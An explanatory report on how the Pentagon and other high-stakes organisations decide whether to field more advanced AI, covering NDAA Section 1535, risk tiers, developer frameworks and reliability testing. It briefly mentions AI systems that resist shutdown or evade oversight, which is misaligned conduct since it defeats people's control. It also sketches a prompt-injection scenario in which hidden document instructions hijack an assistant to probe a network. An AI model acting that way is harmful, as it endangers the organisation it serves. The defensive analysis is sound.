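# Deciding whether to adopt AI systems more advanced than those already in use: methods and pitfalls in defence and other high-stakes settings

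## The decision to field an AI system beyond anything already tested

Organisations that use artificial intelligence for serious work, such as armies, hospitals, weather services and regulators, must repeatedly decide whether to replace a system they know with a more capable one. The decision is difficult because nearly all their evidence about how AI behaves in their own setting comes from weaker systems. It is hardest with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time, because developers release new ones many times a year. In December 2025 the United States Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a policy for such decisions.

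Here, a system means a model together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people through which someone uses it. Fielding a system means putting it into operational use rather than testing it. Organisations always field a model as part of a system, and the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

### One offer, three decisions

A hypothetical military headquarters uses a language model to summarise incoming reports, and a duty officer reads every summary before it goes to the commander. The staff tried this arrangement on 1,000 old reports and found a serious error, such as a wrong location, in ten of the summaries. Officers working at normal speed caught nine of the ten. One bad summary in 1,000 therefore gets through, and the commander has accepted this rate. A supplier then offers a much stronger model, which writes better summaries and can also plan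 the movement of fuel and ammunition. If the staff connect it to the ordering software, it can send out the orders itself.

The most limited way to adopt the stronger model is to use it for the same task. Even then, more serious errors may get through, although the model makes fewer of them. Suppose the old model made ten serious errors per 1,000 summaries and the new one makes four. The officers had learned to recognise the old model's mistakes, such as garbled place names, and caught nine of the ten. The new model's mistakes read smoothly. If the officers catch only two of the four, two get through, which is twice as many as before. The old trial measured the model and its readers together, so the nine-in-ten catch rate does not carry over to a new model.

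Giving the model a new task is a bigger step. An officer can check a summary against the original report, but nobody has a correct supply plan to compare with the model's, and people may discover a bad plan only when the lorries fail to arrive. The risk of error also grows with each step of a plan. If the rate of four per 1,000 applied to each step of a twenty-step plan, and the errors were independent, the chance of every step being sound would be 0.996^20, or about 92%. Roughly one plan in thirteen would contain a serious fault. Even that estimate is optimistic, since the staff measured the error rate on summaries and have no particular reason to expect the same rate in planning.

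The headquarters could also keep the task the same but give the system more authority, so that it acts without an officer's approval. With no officer checking the summaries, all four errors per 1,000 would take effect, and the model itself would have to make only one error per 1,000 to match the original rate. Every figure in the old trial came from a system that included an officer, and removing the officer changes that system more than most changes of model would. If the system sends orders, there is also less time to correct a mistake, because a fuel convoy sent out by mistake has to be called back, while a commander can discard a bad summary.

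Real programmes tend to combine new models with new tasks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 officials announced the addition of two more companies' models to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide portal for generative AI. That alone gives the same users a wider choice of models. But the Pentagon's AI office had also set up a task force, on a 180-day pilot, to place technical experts in operational units. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*, these experts are to build AI into live mission work and support battlefield decisions. The models and the tasks are therefore changing at once, and a unit would learn rather little about either change from good results in general desk work.

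### What Congress ordered

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the full text. The committee's first duty is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", and for reducing their risks. These include systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition of AGI as a hypothetical stage at which AI matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task.

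Section 1535 defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", so the committee will have to decide what "advanced" means and the date at which a system counts as existing. A model more advanced than any that existed when the law passed could be an ordinary product by the time the policy appears. Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which a member of the House of Representatives offered in June 2026, would count a system as advanced if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if it reached benchmark scores that the Secretary would set. A fixed number dates quickly, though, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had already used about three times that many operations in 2020. But without a definition, officials can decide case by case whether the policy applies to them.

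The law applies to more than artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Senate bill of July 2025 proposed a committee with the same reporting date and directed it to analyse adversaries' use of AGI. The enacted version covers "advanced artificial intelligence, including artificial general intelligence". The policy can therefore apply before anyone declares that AGI has arrived, including to the headquarters with the supply planner, whose problem does not involve AGI.

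The committee has two co-chairs, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's Deputy Secretary. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief AI officer. The Secretary can add others. Besides the policy, the committee must forecast where AI technology is heading, study what adversaries are doing with it and how to defend against it, and work out how advanced AI inside the department's networks would affect future commanders.

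They must also produce a strategy for "risk-informed" adoption, with ethical, policy and technical guardrails that prevent misuse and, "to the extent practical", keep "appropriate human decision making". The wording on human override is weaker than news summaries might suggest. Congress asked for an assessment of how advanced AI would affect commanders, including their oversight of mission command (the practice of setting an aim and leaving subordinates to choose the means) and the ability of humans to override AI through technical or other controls. The committee could meet that duty by reporting that override will be difficult. Foushee's amendment would go much further by barring spending on systems that try to resist shutdown or evade oversight, whether or not they succeed.

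The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress on all this by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, and the section does not assign anyone to keep the policy current after that. A separate amendment from June 2026, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would make preparing for AGI a standing duty of the chief AI officer.

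Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, are doubtful, though not dismissive, about how much the committee will achieve. They think a committee with a deadline could force a busy department to plan for something it would otherwise neglect, and they point out that similar committees have spurred action on software and autonomous systems. But Congress gave this one no dedicated staff or budget, and the law requires a meeting only every three months, so the members may meet three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues expect officials this senior to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates, who could draft something that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. They also worry about the eleven months after the report, for which the law sets no further deliverable.

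Outside pressure on the committee has so far focused mostly on rivalry with China. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a staff briefing about the committee within 60 days, in a letter included in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). All six topics he suggested concern China or the rivalry with it, and none covers how the department should test or approve its own systems, which is the committee's first duty under the law.

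As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the Section 1535 committee existed, and no announcement appears to have followed since. This is weak evidence that the committee does not exist, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it or its meetings, and it may have met in private. Two other bodies have confusingly similar remits, but neither is the committee or fulfils its duty to report. The first is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group set up to carry out an accord on "super intelligence" with six frontier developers (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). It held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). The second is the Pentagon's chief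 AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November but, by the department's own account, kept the same mission (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). The head of that office has a seat on the committee.

### What "risk-informed" means

Section 1535 uses "risk-informed" without defining it. The term developed in American nuclear regulation, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's white paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) gives the fullest official account of it. Congress did not say it intended this meaning, but it is the most fully developed one available.

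The white paper breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For decades American regulators dealt explicitly with only the first and third. They chose a set of accidents that a reactor had to withstand, required safety systems for each, and added engineering margins. They considered likelihood only in choosing the accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to quantify the probabilities of reactor accidents, and in 1995 the NRC committed to using such calculations more widely, as a complement to the older methods.

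Under a "risk-based" approach, the decision rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected this approach for reactors, chiefly because an assessment may be incomplete. Under a "risk-informed" approach, officials consider the results together with other factors, such as safety margins, operating experience and defence in depth, which means layering protective measures so that safety never depends wholly on one of them.

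The headquarters example shows why a risk estimate needs a complete list of possible failures. Suppose the commander will tolerate one serious error taking effect per 1,000 orders. Analysts list five ways the new planner could fail, estimate the rate of each, and reach a total of 0.6 per 1,000. Under a risk-based rule, the planner goes into service. But the total leaves out any kind of failure the analysts didn't think of, however likely it is. Months of use would have revealed most such failures in the old summariser. With a system that has new abilities, the list is least complete when the decision is due. A risk-informed commander would use the estimate but still require an officer to approve any order above a certain quantity of fuel, because that limit also protects against failures missing from the list.

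The comparison with reactors makes the risk of AI failure look easier to estimate than it is. Reactor analysts also have little or no data on core damage, according to the white paper, but they can predict it from the failure records of pumps, valves and operators. A language model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, so an estimated probability for a new kind of failure is much closer to a guess.

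The white paper says a risk-informed approach can remove unnecessary conservatism as well as expose places with too little of it, and the NRC's glossary entry, *Risk-informed regulation*, stresses keeping the regulatory burden in proportion to a rule's importance for safety. But because nobody fixes in advance how much weight to give factors other than the risk estimate, an official can call almost any decision risk-informed, including one that puts speed first, as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy does. A written record of which factors overrode the estimate, and why, would at least let someone else check the decision.

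### Testing, authorisation and the risk that remains

The evidence for such a decision comes mostly from two kinds of testing. Engineers carry out developmental testing while they build a system, to learn whether it meets its technical requirements. They might run the supply planner on a thousand past requests and count the orders that name the wrong depot. In operational testing, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions, to learn whether it helps them do their job. Tired officers on a night shift would use the planner while radio links fail and some incoming reports are false. A planner can comfortably pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing, for instance because officers cannot tell in time which of its plans rest on a false report. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees operational testing across the services. The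 director is not among the members Section 1535 names, though the Secretary could add the office.

An authorisation to operate is a formal decision by a named official that a system may run on an organisation's networks at a stated level of risk. It deals mainly with security, such as who can reach the data and what happens if an intruder gets in. For the headquarters, it would establish that the planner may connect to the network, but not that its plans are any good. People sometimes treat the authorisation as general approval of the system.

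Some risk will remain whatever safeguards the staff add, and a named person must accept or refuse this residual risk. For security risks, that person is the official who signs the authorisation. For physical hazards, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E of 2012, requires more senior approval for greater risks. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks, but serious risks go to the programme executive officer and high risks to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. A representative of the users, who will be exposed to the hazard, must also concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

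Basumallik and colleagues describe a stricter route for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials must approve a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Under Secretary for Policy take part both times. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman, who co-chair the Section 1535 committee, therefore already have a role in that decision, while the Under Secretary for Policy has no named seat on the committee. The supply planner is not a weapon, so this review would not apply to it. A programme manager and an authorising official would probably accept its risk, each looking at one part of the system, even if the headquarters later let it send orders on its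 own. Section 1535 does not specify who should accept the risk at that point, so the committee's policy will need to.

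## Sorting systems and uses into risk tiers

Few organisations have enough testers and senior officials to examine every use of AI closely. Many therefore sort systems or uses into risk tiers, which determine how much testing, review and oversight each one needs. The tier often also determines how senior the official who accepts the residual risk must be. If the headquarters put its supply planner in too low a tier, the planner would get too little testing, and someone too junior would approve it.

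### How tiering works

The staff first choose whether to rate a model, a system built around it, or a use, meaning a particular task that particular people do with the system. Rating the model takes only one decision, but it gives letter-writing and fuel orders the same rating. Rating each use allows them to be rated differently but requires more paperwork.

Whoever proposes a use then describes the worst error it could plausibly cause. Most schemes score how severe that error would be and how likely it is. Many also ask whether anyone could undo it, how far the system acts without a person's approval, and how many people it affects. A simple scheme for the headquarters might give these results:

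| Use | Worst plausible error | Can staff undo it? | Who checks first? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | An embarrassing letter | Yes, with a correction | The writer | Low |
| Summarising reports | The commander mistakes the enemy's position | Sometimes | The duty officer | Middle |
| Proposing fuel orders | A unit runs out of fuel | Yes, until an officer approves the order | The supply officer | Middle |
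| Sending fuel orders | A unit runs out of fuel | Only by recalling the convoy | Nobody | High |

A low-tier use might need only a supervisor's agreement and an entry in a register. For a middle-tier use, staff might have to run a trial on past cases and get a named official's signature. A high-tier use might need operational testing, an outside reviewer and a general's signature.

The office that wants the system usually fills in the form, because it knows the job. But it also benefits from a low rating, which brings quicker approval and less work. Another office should therefore at least confirm the ratings that fall near a boundary between tiers.

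If staff rate severity and likelihood from one to five and multiply them, a rare catastrophe scores five, and so does a trivial fault that happens every day. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that grids of this kind can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The likelihood score for a new ability is mostly a guess, and an optimistic guess can put a catastrophic error in a low-risk tier. One remedy is to let severity set a minimum tier, whatever the likelihood.

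Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers assess software by combining severity with the degree of control the software has, rather than by guessing how likely it is to fail. Its drafters thought the failure probability of a single software function too hard to estimate. For an error that could cause severe injury, the standard calls for safety-specific testing if the software only informs an operator's decision. If the software acts on its own, engineers must also analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. This method suits the supply planner quite well except for the code analysis, because nobody can read a language model's billions of numerical weights as they would read code.

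### Tiers set by use

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard, department-wide framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. The team must also set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk". The section does not define the phrase, and Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should have listed at least some of the elements to consider. A natural reading is that the final use matters more than the model's general reputation.

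The law set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for creating the team. The Secretary must name lead organisations for particular areas of AI use by 1 January 2027, the framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A model that the Pentagon adopted when the law passed could therefore run for two years before its first assessment under the framework, and its supplier would probably have replaced it several times by then.

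To count as major, a system must be connected to, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support military activity or a departmental function such as personnel management, and at least 500 people in the department must use it each year. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt. The supply planner, with perhaps a dozen users, would not count as major even if it ordered fuel for a whole division, while a leave-booking assistant with 5,000 users could. An AI agent that carries out thousands of actions for one officer would still have only one user. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may be open to only a few people. The framework could still cover such systems, but the law sets no date for assessing them.

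Britain already has a working scheme. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires staff to rate the ethical risk of each use, including reliability and security, by impact and likelihood. The rating decides who must approve the use. A high enough rating can send a project to ministers even if its cost alone would not. Uses of AI in applying physical force, and "novel and contentious" uses, get special attention. The policy covers logistics planning, so British staff would have to rate the supply planner. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when what they produce carries little risk.

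British officials base the level of approval on residual risk, which they calculate as if the safeguards were in place and working as intended. That assumption is reasonable for a safeguard with a track record, such as a physical lock, but much less so for a human check on a new model. Suppose the planner makes four serious errors per 1,000 orders and the staff assume that officers will catch 90% of them, leaving 0.4 per 1,000. If officers catch only half, two per 1,000 remain, five times the rate the approving official accepted. A more cautious scheme would also record the risk without the safeguard, and would move a use to a higher tier when the gap between the two figures depends on an untested human check.

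American civilian agencies use a simpler division. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they show in writing that a particular use is not. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver.

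M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a separate policy for those systems by early September, consistent with the civilian rules to the extent appropriate. It also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum and its associated guidance, which listed prohibited and high-impact national security uses.

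### The Pentagon's extra tier for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) in effect sorts weapons into two tiers, mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, and it needs the two senior reviews unless an exemption applies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it goes through the ordinary acquisition process. As Lawfare explains, the directive does not ban any type of weapon, although people inside and outside the department often think it does.

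At the first review, officials check that the design allows commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and comes with a testing plan. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. They must also see a demonstration that engineers can reprogramme the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. "Appropriate levels" does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring broader human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon.

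Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. These are mainly operator-supervised defensive systems that fire at incoming objects, such as missiles, in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive does not apply at all to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither the supply planner nor an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network.

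The directive is stronger than most use-based schemes in one respect, because it requires fresh reviews of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. A much more capable model could therefore trigger a review even if the weapon's mission stayed the same, but only if somebody decides that the change is substantial.

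NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect American personnel and allies from the risks of such a quick rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It remains unclear whether the department issued the update on time or what the update changed, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the reviews. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress should know more than the public.

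### Tiers set by ability

AI developers classify their models by the harm they could do if misused or no longer under human control. They test for particular dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses a threshold must have stronger safeguards, regardless of how a customer plans to use it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model could, for example, develop working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a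 High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also covers the risk that a model might undermine human control. The company uses early-warning tests to spot models nearing a level. When a model reaches one, the company must review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before releasing it to outsiders.

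Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long worked in a similar way. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 protections, which combined barriers to misuse with tighter security against theft of the model. Those versions had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic promised to keep assessing that ability. Version 3, from February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and gave more weight to regular published risk reports. These changes loosened the link between a threshold and a fixed response.

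The companies' ratings are therefore hard to compare. In 2025, a model with strong hacking abilities could have reached a formal tier at OpenAI but none at Anthropic, even with identical test scores. A buyer who sees that a model is below its developer's thresholds has to check whether any of them covers the ability in question.

### One replacement under both schemes

Suppose 2,000 staff in an office use an AI assistant to draft letters and briefing notes. It can read documents on a shared drive and run short scripts to make charts. Its current model is poor at finding software flaws. The office rated the assistant low-tier because a person reads every draft and the worst plausible error is an embarrassing letter. The supplier then replaces the model with one that writes better and can also find and exploit software flaws.

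The staff fill in the form again and give the same answers, because the task, the users and the human check have not changed. Under M-25-21, a routine letter would still not be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. JSP 936 calls for reassessment when material changes to scope or outputs suggest a change in risk. The letters look much as before, so British staff could still treat the assistant as an ordinary office tool. Directive 3000.09 would not apply to the assistant in any case. With 2,000 users, the assistant might count as a major system under Section 1533, but the level of assessment would still depend on its use for drafting letters.

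The new model could do far more damage than the old one with the assistant's existing permissions. Suppose each user gives the assistant ten documents a day, and one document in a million contains hidden instructions that take control of it. At 20,000 documents a day, this would happen about once every 50 working days. With the old model, the result might be a nonsensical letter or a leaked paragraph. The new model, though no more likely to be taken over, could run code to look for a way into the rest of the network.

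OpenAI's scheme would flag the new model, quite possibly as High, and require safeguards before release. But the developer would not know that this office lets the assistant run code beside a sensitive drive. The developer's safeguards might block a user who openly asks for an attack but miss an instruction hidden in a document. A government version might also have some safeguards removed so that cyber specialists can use it.

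Rating by ability alone would be the opposite mistake. The same powerful model might correct the spelling of press releases on a computer with no network connection, where its hacking ability matters very little. A weak model that sends fuel orders without approval could do more harm, even though it would not cross any ability threshold. The office needs to know what the model can do, what its permissions let it reach, and what people rely on it for.

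In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies both classify each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of errors, and agree on triggers in advance. A new ability or a pattern of incidents would then automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. For the drafting assistant, a suitable trigger would be any developer rating or test result showing that the new model can exploit software flaws. The office would then have to remove the assistant's ability to run code or move it to a higher tier. Xavier has not tested the framework in practice, and it depends on someone noticing the new ability, but it would catch this replacement, which a form about uses would miss.

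### Where tiers go wrong

Any boundary between tiers creates borderline cases, and officials have reasons to place them in the lower tier. An agency can describe an AI recommendation as one input among several, so that it is not a "principal basis" for the decision. Similarly, a weapon system might rank targets for an operator who approves every one within seconds. Because the operator formally selects the target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and avoids senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and would update the definitions. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software and equipment that finds and attacks a target as a weapon system in its own right.

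The public evidence does not show how well the Pentagon handles these cases. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. Perhaps no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. The directive does say that acquisition rules must require programmes to document any claim that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, so an auditor could at least check those claims.

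Uses can also change gradually. Staff who start by using an assistant for letters may soon paste in intelligence reports and ask which one to believe, and nobody fills in a new form because no new software has been installed. General-purpose assistants make this easy, since the same text box accepts every task. British policy requires staff to reassess risk when a project's scope changes materially, but a gradual change may never produce an obvious moment to do so. Reading a sample of the assistant's logs every few months would probably reveal more than asking managers whether the use has changed.

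Many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose an organisation has 200 low-tier uses, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious incident in a year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, which would not be visible from the assessment of any single use. If every use relies on the same model, the incidents are probably not independent, because one hidden fault might affect all 200 uses at once. That would happen less often, but the organisation could lose all its AI tools in the same week. A register that groups uses by model would show this exposure. Under JSP 936, staff should consider failures that cascade between connected systems, but rating each use separately does little to help them do so.

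Waivers let an organisation act when the normal process would be too slow, but they also remove scrutiny when people are most hurried. Directive 3000.09 does not define the "urgent military need" that allows a waiver of the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver and several ambiguous terms when it revised the policy. Since December 2025, Section 1061 of the defence act has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress can then object, but the weapon may already be in use. An expected duration is also a weaker safeguard than an expiry date, after which the weapon would have to pass the review it had skipped.

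### Why organisations still need tiers

Treating every use alike would probably be worse than sorting them imperfectly. Suppose a review team has 3,000 working hours a year for 300 uses, and a proper operational test takes 200 hours. If the team divides its time equally, each use gets ten hours and none can be tested properly. If it instead spends two hours sorting each use, it has 2,400 hours left, enough for 12 full tests. Suppose 12 of the uses are dangerous and the sorting finds nine. Those nine get a proper test, and the other three get only the two hours of sorting.

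Testers are in short supply, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would give that office more work by writing the review of autonomous weapons into law. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the records included each system's tier, reviewers could see which low-tier systems had caused serious trouble and correct the sorting.

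The team could also give up one full test and spend the 200 hours on spot checks of low-tier uses. At 20 hours each, it could check ten of the 288. Ten chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the three dangerous uses. The team would do better to start with uses whose model has recently changed and whose permissions give access to something valuable, which would put the drafting assistant near the top.

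## How much evidence testing can supply

Once an organisation has put a use in a high tier, it must decide how many trials are enough. Even a perfect test result proves less than most people expect, which matters most where a single failure would be very serious.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the headquarters gives its supply planner n past requests and finds no serious error. If the planner has the same chance p of a serious error on every request, and the results are independent of each other, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

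(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. A planner with a higher failure rate would pass a test of this length less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 1,000 a day for 30 days, which is as long as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy allows between a model's public release and its deployment. Somebody also has to judge every result. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a fuel order, 1,000 orders a day would keep about 21 officers busy full time. Any failure during the trial raises the number further:

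| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose the column before the trial starts. If they extend the trial whenever the planner fails, a bad planner gets several chances to pass.

A planner that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One whose true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build something much better than the buyer asked for, or persuade the buyer to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

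### Software that must almost never fail

Showing that a system meets the commander's limit of one serious error per 1,000 orders takes 3,000 trials without a serious error, which is expensive but possible. Civil aviation has long used a figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets that figure would take three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

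In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see it fail. The engineers then checked whether any shortcut would help.

One shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same software and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could together make a very reliable system. But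 when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same problem would arise if the headquarters used a second language model to check the planner. If each model missed 1 bad order in 100 independently, both would miss only 1 in 10,000, but if the same reports confused both models, the joint rate could be close to 1 in 100.

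Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing. For that observer, the program has a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a 50% chance of lasting another thousand, and it would take a billion such hours to support the same chance of lasting a billion more.

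A developer's reputation adds little evidence. If a developer's last ten products all met their target and the observer had no earlier opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the eleventh will meet it too, which is good enough for an office assistant but not for a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini also used failure data from a command and control system to show that testing brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, because the common faults had appeared early and each later repair removed a rarer one.

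Despite these results, the aviation target is not absurd, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But nobody can confirm beforehand that software meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a claim that it does. British nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well engineers had built it, so plants needed separate protection. The commander's cap on unapproved fuel orders works the same way.

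In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough simulated trials, however, the main doubts become whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software marks the results correctly. This applies well to language models, because a million answers are much harder to judge than to generate.

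### What a predecessor's record is worth

A supplier may argue that a new model needs little testing because the old one worked well for two years. Bayesian statistics can take that record into account through a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. After n trials without a failure, the assessor multiplies the probability of each rate x by (1 − x)^n, the chance that a system with that rate would pass them all, and rescales the results to add up to one. High failure rates become much less probable. After a short test, though, the result still depends heavily on the prior, and two experts may choose very different priors.

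Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues have developed, requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Among all the priors that agree with those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the worst answer. Even a small chance of a high failure rate can then dominate the result. In an example by Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% sure of a failure rate of 1 in 10 million but allows a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the rate the assessor thinks likely.

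Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to a new system that takes over an old one's job. In their simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. The assessor claims nothing else. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, a new system that is "no worse" is exactly as bad as the old one, and a new system that is worse fails every time. The expected failure rate is then:

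c × 0.001 + (1 − c) × 1

If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, this gives 0.001, the old failure rate. At 99% confidence it gives 0.011, and at 90% it gives 0.1009, about a hundred times the old rate.

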